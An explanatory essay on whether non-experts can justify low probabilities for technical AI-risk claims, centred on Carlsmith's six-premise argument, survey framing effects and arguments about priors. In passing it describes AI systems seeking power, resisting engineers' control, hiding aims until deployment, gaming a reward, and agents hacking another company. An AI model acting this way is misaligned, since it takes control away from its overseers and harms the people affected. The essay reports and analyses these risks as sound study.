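# Can a non-technical person reasonably give low probabilities to technical claims about AI safety?

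## The question and the chain of claims behind it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. People who work on the subject often give their estimate of this risk as a percentage called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Someone who says 10% has at least implicitly taken a view on what engineers will be able to build, whether companies will want to build it, whether its makers can control it, and what happens if they can't. Some of these are technical claims, meaning claims that take specialist knowledge to assess. The knowledge needed here is mostly of machine learning (the method behind current AI, in which a program acquires its abilities from data) and AI alignment (the study of how to make such systems do what their makers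 intend). A layperson is someone who cannot assess a technical claim from the field's own evidence and arguments. Whether someone is a layperson depends on the claim, so an economist may be a layperson about neural networks but an expert on what firms will pay for.

In September 2026 many laypeople met these percentages for the first time. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on 8 September that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the post drew more than 150 million views, according to the L.A. Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* pointed out that such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty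 inside a lab. People outside hear it as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave the same odds of a plane crashing.

Sceptics replied that the number had no basis. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the figure sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim without data behind it. She also restated Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which makes the deadline about six years earlier and shows how easily a probability can be attached to a different claim. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quoted Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

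A reader without training can examine the parts of Hubinger's figure separately, even if Hinton doesn't know the answer. In a follow-up that appears in the International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Hubinger rated the risk from current models as "low". He was worried about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, which he expects to arise as AI systems improve their own successors. He had also written that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning such a system. A reader could accept that Anthropic has no plan yet but doubt that superintelligence will arise this way.

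### What the numbers mean

A credence is a probability that expresses how strongly a person believes a claim. Someone whose credence in rain this afternoon is 70% should think that a ticket paying £10 if it rains is worth about £7. They can have this credence without records of past weather, though records would help them form a better one. This partly answers Shendruk, because Hubinger's 10% expresses a belief, not a measurement. It doesn't show whether that belief is well founded.

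A conditional probability is the probability of one thing if another is true. Suppose a traveller's first train has a 20% chance of running late, and if it does, she has a 50% chance of missing her connection. The chance of both is 20% × 50% = 10%. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), where the bar means "given". The 50% applies only to days when the first train is late. If she instead uses her chance of missing the connection across all days, say 10%, she allows for the punctual days twice and gets 2%.

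The same rule extends to any number of steps. Each claim in the chain is a premise, and a person estimates its probability assuming all the earlier premises are true. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives a chain estimate. A person can also make a direct estimate by assigning a probability to the conclusion without going through the steps.

Large differences between small probabilities are easy to miss when they are written as percentages. A 1% chance that an airline loses a suitcase and a 0.1% chance both sound like "probably fine", but over a thousand flights the first means about ten lost suitcases and the second about one. Log-odds make the difference easier to see. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), so 50% becomes 0, 10% becomes −2.2, 1% becomes −4.6 and 0.1% becomes −6.9. Going from 1% to 0.1% lowers the log-odds by 2.3, while going down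 from 50% by the same 0.9 percentage points lowers them by only 0.04. An observation that is ten times likelier if a claim is false than if it is true also lowers the log-odds by 2.3, whatever the starting probability. So a person who says 0.1% when a neighbour says 1% is in effect claiming to have that much more evidence against the claim.

Calibration is the match between a person's probabilities and what happens. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gave a 70% chance of rain, and a season or two is enough to check. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way. Harford describes the method of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, which is to tie the forecast to an objective outcome, set a deadline and wait. Harford calls this "not wholly satisfactory" for forecasts of extinction. Tetlock is now involved in a project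 that puts probabilities on AI disasters of many sizes, starting from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, because people can at least observe the smaller ones. It is an open question how far a good record on small disasters carries over to the largest. Another partial remedy is to split the forecast into claims, some of which can be checked before any extinction would occur.

### Carlsmith's six premises

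Joe Carlsmith set out such a chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Its six premises together imply an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, and he gave each one a probability. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His doctorate is in philosophy, according to Forethought's profile page, *Joe Carlsmith*, so he too had to rely on other people's work for parts of the argument.

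The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, named after three properties. They have *advanced* capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They *plan*, using a model of the world to choose actions that further an objective. They are also *strategically* aware, meaning their model can represent what they would gain from power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, plans but is not strategically aware, because its model covers only the game.

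In this argument, power-seeking means active efforts by an AI system to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of a problem with its objectives. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends power only to town A, although its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. This behaviour is harmful and misaligned, but not yet power-seeking. It would be power-seeking if the system hacked into extra computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers trying to take back control of the grid. The reason to expect such behaviour is that power helps with almost any objective, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Carlsmith finds this idea plausible, but also lists it among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

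| Premise, given all earlier ones | Carlsmith's number (2021) | Product so far | Knowledge it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | Machine learning |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Economics, some machine learning |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power once in use than to build ones that would, yet look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | Machine learning, especially alignment |
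| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Machine learning, politics |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Politics, security, some machine learning |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Ethics |

The chain estimate is therefore about 5%. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith's 40% on premise 5 is the probability that AI disempowers humanity if AI systems have already done more than a trillion dollars of damage, equivalent to about six Hurricane Katrinas. It is not his overall probability that AI will disempower humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) restates the same six premises as claims that don't depend on one another, which suits a philosopher who wants to attack them one at a time.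 A reader who assigned probabilities to that version could not simply multiply them.

Carlsmith based his probabilities on quite different kinds of reasons. For premise 1, he relied on forecasts, including a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that gave "transformative" AI by 2070 a probability of more than 65%, and he thought anything under 10% was "weirdly confident". He gave premise 2 a probability of 80%, leaving 20% for the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems will do the work, so that few people need a single system that plans and is strategically aware.

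He gives premise 3 only 40%, which may look low to someone who expects full alignment to be very difficult, because a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. Liability and regulation should also discourage firms from releasing systems they cannot vouch for. The premise could still hold because a system might hide its aims until after deployment, or because competition might push firms to release something they partly distrust. He gives premise 4 a higher probability because it assumes that people already have tempting and dangerous systems within reach, but he doesn't go higher still because smaller accidents might provoke a response in time. He admits that he hasn't thought very much about premise 6.

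He asks readers to treat all of this as tentative. His own low and high values for the premises gave totals of about 0.1% and about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit every premise. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, and then as an argument that humanity will be fine. The results agreed with the original, but he gave the agreement little weight because he had grown so used to the six premises.

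In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his total had risen above 10%. The note gives no new numbers for the premises, so readers cannot tell which ones changed. Raising premise 3 to 60% and premise 5 to 55% would bring the product to 10.6%, but many other changes would also put it above 10%. He later described himself, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, as substantially more worried about misalignment than the median view at his new employer.

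### What has changed since 2021, and what a layperson can judge

The six numbers date from April 2021, when Carlsmith could still wonder whether GPT-3, the large text-predicting model of the day, did anything like planning. Events since then have affected the first two premises most. By September 2026, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), companies were giving AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, jobs such as comparing insurance plans and negotiating contracts. Axios described leaps within a single year in autonomy, hacking ability and the capacity to speed up AI research. Anyone who still gives premise 1 only 65%, with more than four decades left to run, needs a reason for so much doubt. Premise 2 looks stronger too, since firms plainly pay for agents, although an agent that negotiates a supply contract need not be an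 APS system.

The evidence on the later premises is harder to interpret. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of 700 agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company, and the L.A. Times reported a sharp rise in such loss-of-control incidents. No incident could settle premise 6, but these make premise 4 easier to imagine, even though the damage is still far below a trillion dollars. They also show that current methods sometimes fail, which is some evidence for premise 3, but premise 3 is about how hard the failures will be to fix in much more capable systems.

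Premise 3 is the hardest for a layperson to judge. Thorstad argues that the classic failures come from very simple systems, such as an agent that was rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view and learned to put a bucket over its head. He thinks language models understand human morality well enough that we cannot assume they would misread a goal so badly. Hubinger, who works on alignment, sees no plan for aligning superintelligence. The disagreement is partly about whether a system that understands what people want will also pursue it. That depends on how training shapes a network's goals, which even specialists find hard to inspect.

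A person can also easily judge the wrong claim. A table in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) pairs premise 3 with a simpler and much weaker statement, that some capable AI systems will develop goals misaligned with human goals. This statement leaves out the comparison of difficulty and what looks attractive to deploy, so a person could sensibly give it a probability of 90% and premise 3 only 40%.

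Other premises are easier for a layperson to assess. According to the L.A. Times, optimists reply that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world, which would make the worst attempts easy to stop. That is an objection to premise 5, and a reader who knows something about governments or infrastructure can begin to weigh it. Premise 6 faces objections from population ethics. One, which does not depend on machine learning, is that a world is no worse if people who could have existed never do.

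Suppose a reader with no technical training finds premise 3 far-fetched and gives it 2% where Carlsmith gave it 40%, but agrees with him about everything else. Her estimate for the whole chain is 0.26% instead of 5.1%, and the entire difference comes from the claim she knows least about. Whether her 2% is reasonable depends on how low a probability a layperson may give a single claim she cannot assess herself. It also depends on how her errors and Carlsmith's affect the result when the probabilities are multiplied. People who have studied premise 3 for years disagree about it, so she also has to decide how much weight to give their estimates against her own.

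## How non-experts arrive at a probability for one technical claim

The reader who gave Carlsmith's premise 3 a probability of 2% can't assess evidence about neural networks, so she probably felt that the premise was far-fetched and then chose a number to match. Psychologists have studied how people choose such numbers. The choice depends on the form the answer has to take, what people do when they have no idea, how simple the subject seemed when they read about it, and who they have just heard speak.

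### The answer scale

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy) estimated the chances of global disasters. The Institute also put some of the questions to 912 members of the public. Bridget Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the Institute, describes them as college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US. When asked for a percentage, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% and the chance of extinction caused by AI at 2%.

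The researchers then gave the same group a different form, which listed about ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in X in "1 in X". The median answer was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, describes the experiment in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

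The estimated probability that AI will cause extinction fell by a factor of about 600,000, from −3.9 to −17.2 in log-odds. To justify that change, a person would need to observe something about 600,000 times more likely if AI will not cause extinction than if it will. But the new form contained no evidence about AI, only a list of examples involving coins, lightning and presidents.

The examples and the unit had changed at the same time, and readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about which mattered more. One thought that people who see a percentage sign give answers between 1% and 99%, because everyday percentages are about things like elections. Another suspected that the rare events on the list mattered more. The commenters suggested showing some people the rare events as percentages, and showing others the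 "1 in X" form with more common examples, such as a die landing on five or death in a car accident (1 in 100).

In a related test, Karger's team removed the rarest events from the list, and several respondents then chose the lowest number left. Karger thinks these people may have a poor sense of small probabilities, or may only want to express that the risk is very low, and so pick the bottom of whatever scale they are given. If the second explanation is right, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is their credence, and they may not have a number in mind at all.

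People who find something very unlikely tend to give it a higher number when they answer on a percentage scale. The smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%, which is already high for human extinction. Karger's example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a New York Times journalist asked her for the chance that AI causes human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist and put it at about 15%.

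A list of rare events tends to lower people's estimates, but examples can also lead people to raise estimates that are too low. During the interview Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger gave as roughly right. Rodriguez knew a little about both dangers, so she could reason that stings probably kill more people than lightning does. A person with no idea how neural networks acquire goals can't judge in the same way whether premise 3 is more or less likely than death by lightning.

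The ratio between the two answers changed much less than the answers themselves. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes on the first form and 50% on the second. The comparison is rough because these are medians of separate questions, but it suggests that people can have a fairly stable view of how two risks compare without a stable view of how large either one is.

The effect also makes it harder to interpret agreement between the public and experts. In *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (2023), David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, noted that the public's 2% for AI was close to the AI experts' 3%. He concluded that both groups see AI as a pressing existential risk, though he called the basis for their agreement "obscure". They may agree partly because both groups answered in percentages. It's unclear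 how much experts' answers would change on the other form. An Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, expected the effect to be smaller for experts, most of whom had already formed careful views, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. When Karger gave the interview, the Institute had not yet tested the effect on either group.

These questions were all about extinction, the last step in the chain. The scale matters less for a single premise that someone finds about as likely as not, since a list of rare events will hardly move her from 40% to 1 in a million. It can matter more for a reader who finds premise 3 far-fetched. Her 2% may just be how she expresses "very unlikely" as a percentage, and she might have written 1 in 10,000 if she had seen the examples about lightning and presidents.

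### Fifty per cent and equal shares

People who have no idea often write 50%. In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin studied surveys in which surprisingly many answers were exactly 50%. Their explanation was that respondents think of the phrase "fifty-fifty", which in ordinary speech can mean "I don't know" as well as "the chances are equal", and write down the matching number. The following year, they and other colleagues reported that people gave fewer such answers when they saw a scale marked from 0 to 100% than when they had to come up with a number unaided.

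In *Teen Expectations for Significant Life Events* (2000), Fischhoff and colleagues analysed a large US survey that asked 15- and 16-year-olds for their chance of dying within the next year. The average answer was nearly 20%, partly because some teenagers answered 50%, while the true figure is below 0.1%. The teenagers probably didn't expect one in five of their classmates to die within a year.

Someone who writes 50% to mean "I don't know" gives too high a number if the claim is unlikely and too low a number if it is likely. Suppose a person has never thought about premise 6, the ethical one, and writes 50%. Carlsmith gave it 95%, so her figure is just over half of his. If she also writes 50% for premise 3, the one about alignment, her figure is ten points higher than his. Anyone who sees only her numbers will think she is more sceptical than Carlsmith about ethics and more worried about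 alignment, even though she hasn't disagreed with him on either premise.

Writing 50% to mean "no idea" also distorts averages. If 90 people out of 100 give a claim 1% and the other ten have no idea and write 50%, the mean is 5.9%, almost six times what the 90 believe. The median is still 1%, which is one reason to prefer medians when summarising lay opinion.

Survey designers can explain the probability scale, which may discourage people from writing 50% when they mean "I don't know". Before asking respondents to forecast whether AI systems will have subjective experience, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) told them that 50% means an event is as likely to occur as not, and that 0% means it is certain never to occur. This explanation doesn't help much with small probabilities, because it describes 10%, 1% and 0.01% all as "more likely not to occur than to occur".

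A person who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question can often restate it as a question with more than two answers, so 50% isn't the only probability she could defend as fair. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the coming week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both wordings describe the same event, but the first suggests two possibilities, that Sunday is hotter or that it isn't, and people's answers leaned towards 1/2. The second suggests seven possible days, and the answers leaned towards 1/7. Psychologists call this partition dependence, because the answer depends on how a person has divided up the possibilities.

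Premise 3 is easy to divide in different ways. As a yes-or-no question, it invites 50%. But someone could also list three possibilities:

- safe systems are not much harder to build than unsafe ones;
- they are much harder to build, but the unsafe ones don't look attractive to deploy;
- they are much harder to build, and the unsafe ones look attractive anyway.

Only the last of these three possibilities is premise 3, so dividing the probability equally gives it 33%. Splitting the first possibility into "today's methods are enough" and "somebody finds a better method in time" lowers that to 25%, although nothing about AI has changed.

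People usually adjust for what they know, but not enough. Suppose a person's knowledge, properly used, would support 10%, but she starts by giving every possibility an equal probability and then moves only halfway to 10%. With two possibilities, she starts at 50% and stops at 30%. With four, she starts at 25% and stops at 17.5%. With twenty, she starts at 5% and stops at 7.5%. So her estimate for an unlikely claim is too high when the list of possibilities is short and too low when it is long enough. An optimist who describes nine ways for things to go well and one for them to go badly may therefore lower a listener's probability of a bad outcome before giving any evidence, and a pessimist can raise it by listing failures.

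Fox and Robert Clemen, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), found that the bias gets weaker as people know more about the subject, though even leading decision analysts showed it. Laypeople are therefore especially prone to it when judging claims they can't assess.

### Explanations that are easy to follow

Most people who give a number for premise 3 have read or heard something about it, usually in a version for the general public. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (2017), Scharrer, Rupieper, Stadtler and colleagues gave laypeople real articles about scientific findings, some from popular outlets and some written for specialists. After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their own judgement of them than after reading the specialist ones. The researchers call this the easiness effect. A reader who can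 follow every sentence may assume she can also judge whether the sentences are true. But the writer may have made the article easy by leaving out the conflicting results and conditions she would need to judge the claims.

Anybody can see what went wrong in Thorstad's story of the tomato agent with the bucket over its head. A popular article could use the story to argue that training can't reliably give a system the goals its makers want, which would tend to raise a reader's probability for premise 3. Another could tell the same story and add Thorstad's point that language models are much less likely to misread a goal, which would tend to lower it. Both articles are easy to follow, and either is likely to leave her more confident than she should be.

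People also overrate their understanding of things they have known all their lives. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), had people rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks. Participants rated themselves lower after writing out, step by step, how some of the devices work. The drop was much smaller when they had to name capital cities or retell the plot of a film, so people are especially prone to think they understand how something works when they don't. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

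A reader could try the same thing on premise 3 by writing down how training gives a network something like a goal, how a system that shares its makers' aims would differ from one that only behaves well during training, and why engineers would or wouldn't be able to tell them apart. Most laypeople would probably get stuck within a few lines. The familiar words may be part of the problem. We use "goal", "seek" and "deceive" to talk about people, so a sentence about a network's goals seems much clearer than one about its gradients (the quantities training uses to adjust the network), although both may describe the same process.

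Recognising that you don't understand a claim doesn't necessarily change the probability you give it. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated earlier experiments in which people had to explain how a political policy would work (*Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, 2021). Afterwards, participants admitted that they understood the policies less well than they had thought, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. A person could likewise realise that she doesn't understand premise 3 and still keep her probability at 2%. It isn't obvious where she should move it, since not understanding a claim is no evidence for or against it.

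### An hour with a persuasive speaker

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, for example that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

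About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change in the median looks larger because the median could only move by whole ranges. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 went up and 6 went down.

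The people who said they had known little about the subject changed their probabilities most. Of these 15, nine raised their probability and none lowered it, and their mean rose by 12 percentage points. The mean rose by 3 points among the 32 who said they had already heard or read a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their probability and two lowered it, which is too few to show a trend. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months in the Institute's tournament without materially changing each other's views.

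The survey can't show how far a typical layperson would move. Its participants had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before the talk, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk. He and Kestin acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and may have felt social pressure to give higher numbers after hearing him, even anonymously. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. The survey asked about prior familiarity only at the end, after an hour of unfamiliar arguments that could have made people feel they had known little before. No second audience heard a sceptic, so we can't tell how much of the change was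 due to Soares's arguments and how much to hearing any capable speaker.

The answer scale may have mattered here too. If attendees had picked among the seven ranges at random, the expected mean would have been 50%, with 57% of answers at 40% or above, because four of the seven ranges are. The actual figures before the talk were 50.5% and 57%. The attendees weren't picking at random, since 61% chose the same range again an hour later, compared with the one in seven expected from random picks. But the group figures don't show whether attendees gave considered high estimates or the answers were just spread across the available options. The lowest option also covered everything from 4.9% down to zero, so a person who believed 1 in 30 million had to give the same answer as one who believed 4%.

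Confidence also rose, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale for the whole group and by 0.8 for those with little prior familiarity. People whose probability went up also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they were updating their beliefs. The readers of popular science articles also became more confident and more likely to agree with the claims, so the pattern would look much the same if the talk had mainly made the subject seem easy, though Kestin and Soares may still be right. In an hour, people can learn the main arguments, but probably not how to check the ones that depend on machine learning.

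### What a lay number may be recording

A layperson's 2% for premise 3 could be a real credence, but it could also be her way of writing "very unlikely" on a percentage form, what was left after she assigned probabilities to a long list of happier possibilities, or the effect of a good article by a sceptic. Another layperson might write 50% only because she has no idea. Because the errors go in both directions, raising or lowering all lay estimates would not correct them. Karger suggests that people who use such numbers in a model treat the choice of form as one more source of uncertainty and widen the range accordingly.

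A reader can at least test her probability by comparing it with others. Coin flips make a convenient scale because their odds are easy to work out and cover the whole range. Six heads in a row has a probability of about 1.6%, ten in a row about 0.1%, and 25 in a row about 1 in 34 million. If she believes premise 3 has a probability of 2%, she should find it slightly more likely than six heads in a row and about twenty times as likely as ten. She can also try a narrower claim, such as that premise 3 is true and engineers discover the problem only after deployment. If she gives this 2% as well, she should be almost certain that engineers would discover the problem too late if premise 3 were true. If she isn't almost certain of that, at least one of her numbers is wrong.

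It's not yet clear which way of asking the question gives the most accurate answers. Karger described an experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, that asks about rare events whose true frequency researchers already know, so the answers can be scored. With a few hundred participants so far, some ways of asking had produced more accurate forecasts than others, but Karger wasn't sure the result would hold up. It also may not apply to premise 3, which has no base rate, unlike lightning. For now, a reader whose answers range from 2% to 1 in 10,000 depending on how the question is asked can reasonably call the premise unlikely, but she doesn't yet have a number precise enough to multiply with the other five.

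## When a low probability is justified without technical knowledge

A reader whose number for premise 3 changes with the answer form may still be justified in calling the premise unlikely. Her credence is reasonable if her evidence supports it, whether or not it is accurate. Suppose a mechanic inspects a used car and finds nothing wrong, and the buyer puts the chance of a breakdown in the first month at 2%. If the gearbox fails a week later, his 2% was still reasonable. Another buyer who says 2% because he likes the colour is unreasonable, even if his car runs for years.

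A reasonable credence also doesn't settle what it would be prudent to do. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. The reader who gave premise 3 a probability of 2% estimated 0.26% for the whole chain, which is 26,000 times that limit. She could be right about premise 3 and still want precautions. One objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could then block anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price thinks this is a fair point about tiny probabilities, but the probabilities given by worried AI researchers are far from tiny.

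The stakes don't make premise 3 any likelier, though, so she shouldn't raise her 2% just because extinction would be terrible.

### The denial is also a technical claim

If a non-technical person gives premise 3 a probability of 2%, she gives 98% to its denial, that systems which don't seek power will not be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy. Checking the denial takes the same knowledge of training and neural networks as checking the premise. Her low number is a confident position in a technical argument, even if it can feel like a way of staying out of one. She should be willing to stake £98 to win £2 on the denial.

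That doesn't make 2% unreasonable. A person can be almost certain that her lottery ticket will lose without knowing how the machine mixes the balls, because she knows roughly how many combinations there are. For premise 3, she would need a similar fact that makes the premise unlikely and that she can know without being able to assess the machine learning.

### Grounds for starting low

One possible justification for a low probability is that the claim is very specific. A bus is more likely to be late than to be exactly seven minutes late, and each added detail can only lower the probability. Stories about AI catastrophe are often full of detail. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe some that forecasters wrote for the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. In one, an AI cools the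 planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipes out humanity. Anyone can give that story a very low probability. But premise 3 is less specific. It compares how hard it is to build two kinds of system, and many different stories would make it true. Someone who gives 1% to each of ten mutually exclusive stories is committed to a 10% probability that one of them is true.

A non-technical person can also draw on the record of past alarms. People have often predicted that a new technology would end the world, and it hasn't. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much this should lower her probability. The rule starts by treating every possible rate of true alarms as equally likely, and after n false alarms in a row it gives the next one a 1/(n+2) probability of being true. Twenty false alarms give 1 in 22, or about 4.5%, and she would need 998 to get down to 0.1%.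 The record is also less informative than it looks, because if an extinction alarm had ever been right, nobody would be left to count it. And these alarms were about the conclusion of a chain of claims, which can turn out false because nobody built the machine or because governments stepped in. Neither has much to do with how hard it is to make AI systems safe.

It's also hard to know which record to use. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone who counts about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed humanity, and puts the risk from AI near 0%. An opponent counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent human-like species succeeded an older one and wiped it out, and puts the risk near 100%. The biology is imprecise, but the example still shows that the choice of record must be argued for.

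The argument that best fits laypeople is that bad arguments can easily persuade them. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history, and finding him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct too, and so on through several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other crackpots, who convinced him just as thoroughly even though their theories contradicted one another. He decided that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history and should stop letting such arguments change his mind.

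Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, a person multiplies the odds of a claim by how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a non-technical person is convinced by 90% of the arguments for true claims in some field and 60% of the arguments for false ones. Finding an argument convincing should then multiply her odds by 1.5, which raises a probability of 2% to about 3%. If false arguments convince her as often as true ones, the factor is 1 and she should stay at 2%.

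With AI risk, there is another reason the factor may be close to 1. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere points out that a small and intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community has put the same effort into the opposite case. People who find the idea silly mostly work on other things. A reader would therefore meet many polished arguments for danger even if the danger were small. One of Sempere's colleagues added that defenders of evolution had similarly accumulated arguments against creationists, and the defenders were right. So the imbalance is a reason to give the arguments less weight, but not to treat them as evidence against the danger.

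But being hard to persuade only keeps her near the number she began with. Someone who starts at 40% has the same reason to stay at 40%, and both should be as wary of reassuring arguments as of frightening ones. On ancient history, Alexander accepted what professors of archaeology believe rather than returning to his first hunch. The philosopher Michael Huemer, in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), likewise argues that on many controversial questions a non-specialist does better to adopt the specialists' view, or to form no view, than to weigh the arguments herself. Specialists disagree about premise 3, so neither course leads directly to a low number. Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and he puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%.

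Brian Chau, in *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, defends much lower numbers and objects to the habit of giving any conceivable disaster at least a 1% chance. He argues that probabilities in large systems tend toward 0 or 1. For example, the chance that 20 coins all land heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it is below one in a trillion. He finds the same pattern in large random networks, which almost certainly contain no route that visits every point exactly once until the number of connections passes a threshold, and almost certainly contain one soon after. He also argues from history that scientific and industrial revolutions began with a burst of progress and then slowed, long before reaching anything like superintelligence.

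Even if Chau is right about large systems, a layperson may not know which side of the threshold she is on. If she is 98% sure that the true chance of something is practically 0, and gives a 2% chance to its being practically 1, her credence is about 2%. Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety, similarly objected that however large the system is, the person thinking about it is a small one and can be wrong. Chau answered that historical patterns are evidence, and that his critics should produce contrary evidence or a definite flaw in his method instead of just saying he could be wrong. That's a fair demand on people who want to change his mind, but it doesn't show that his historical pattern is strong enough to justify a probability of one in a million. Slowing progress also bears mainly on premise 1, whether anyone can build such systems at all. One reader who found the essay convincing still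 put the chance of extinction at a low percentage, after adding up several ways it could happen and declining to give any of them zero.

### Why uncertainty is not reassurance

The philosopher Richard Chappell argues that we should give at least a 1% chance to superintelligence arriving within five years, because nothing in principle prevents it and we can't be confident that it is more than a decade away. An AI researcher replied that superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive in any particular decade, that current language models lack abilities it would need, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Chappell answered that it is more likely than average to arrive in a decade with surprising progress, when some experts expect much more. He also stressed that a 1% chance is a modest claim. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's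 planned computer could do. On Chappell's view, she could have been about 99% sure that progress would soon hit an obstacle while still allowing a 1% chance that it wouldn't.

They were arguing about timing, which belongs to premise 1, but the same reasoning applies to premise 3. A probability of 0.1% means odds of 999 to 1 against. If a person would call the premise a toss-up before looking at any evidence, then to reach those odds she needs evidence about a thousand times more likely if the premise is false than if it is true. The researcher could reply that she shouldn't have started from a toss-up, and he would be right if the claim conflicted with known physics. But premise 3 conflicts with no known law, and it claims that one kind of engineering will be hard, which is often true of engineering.

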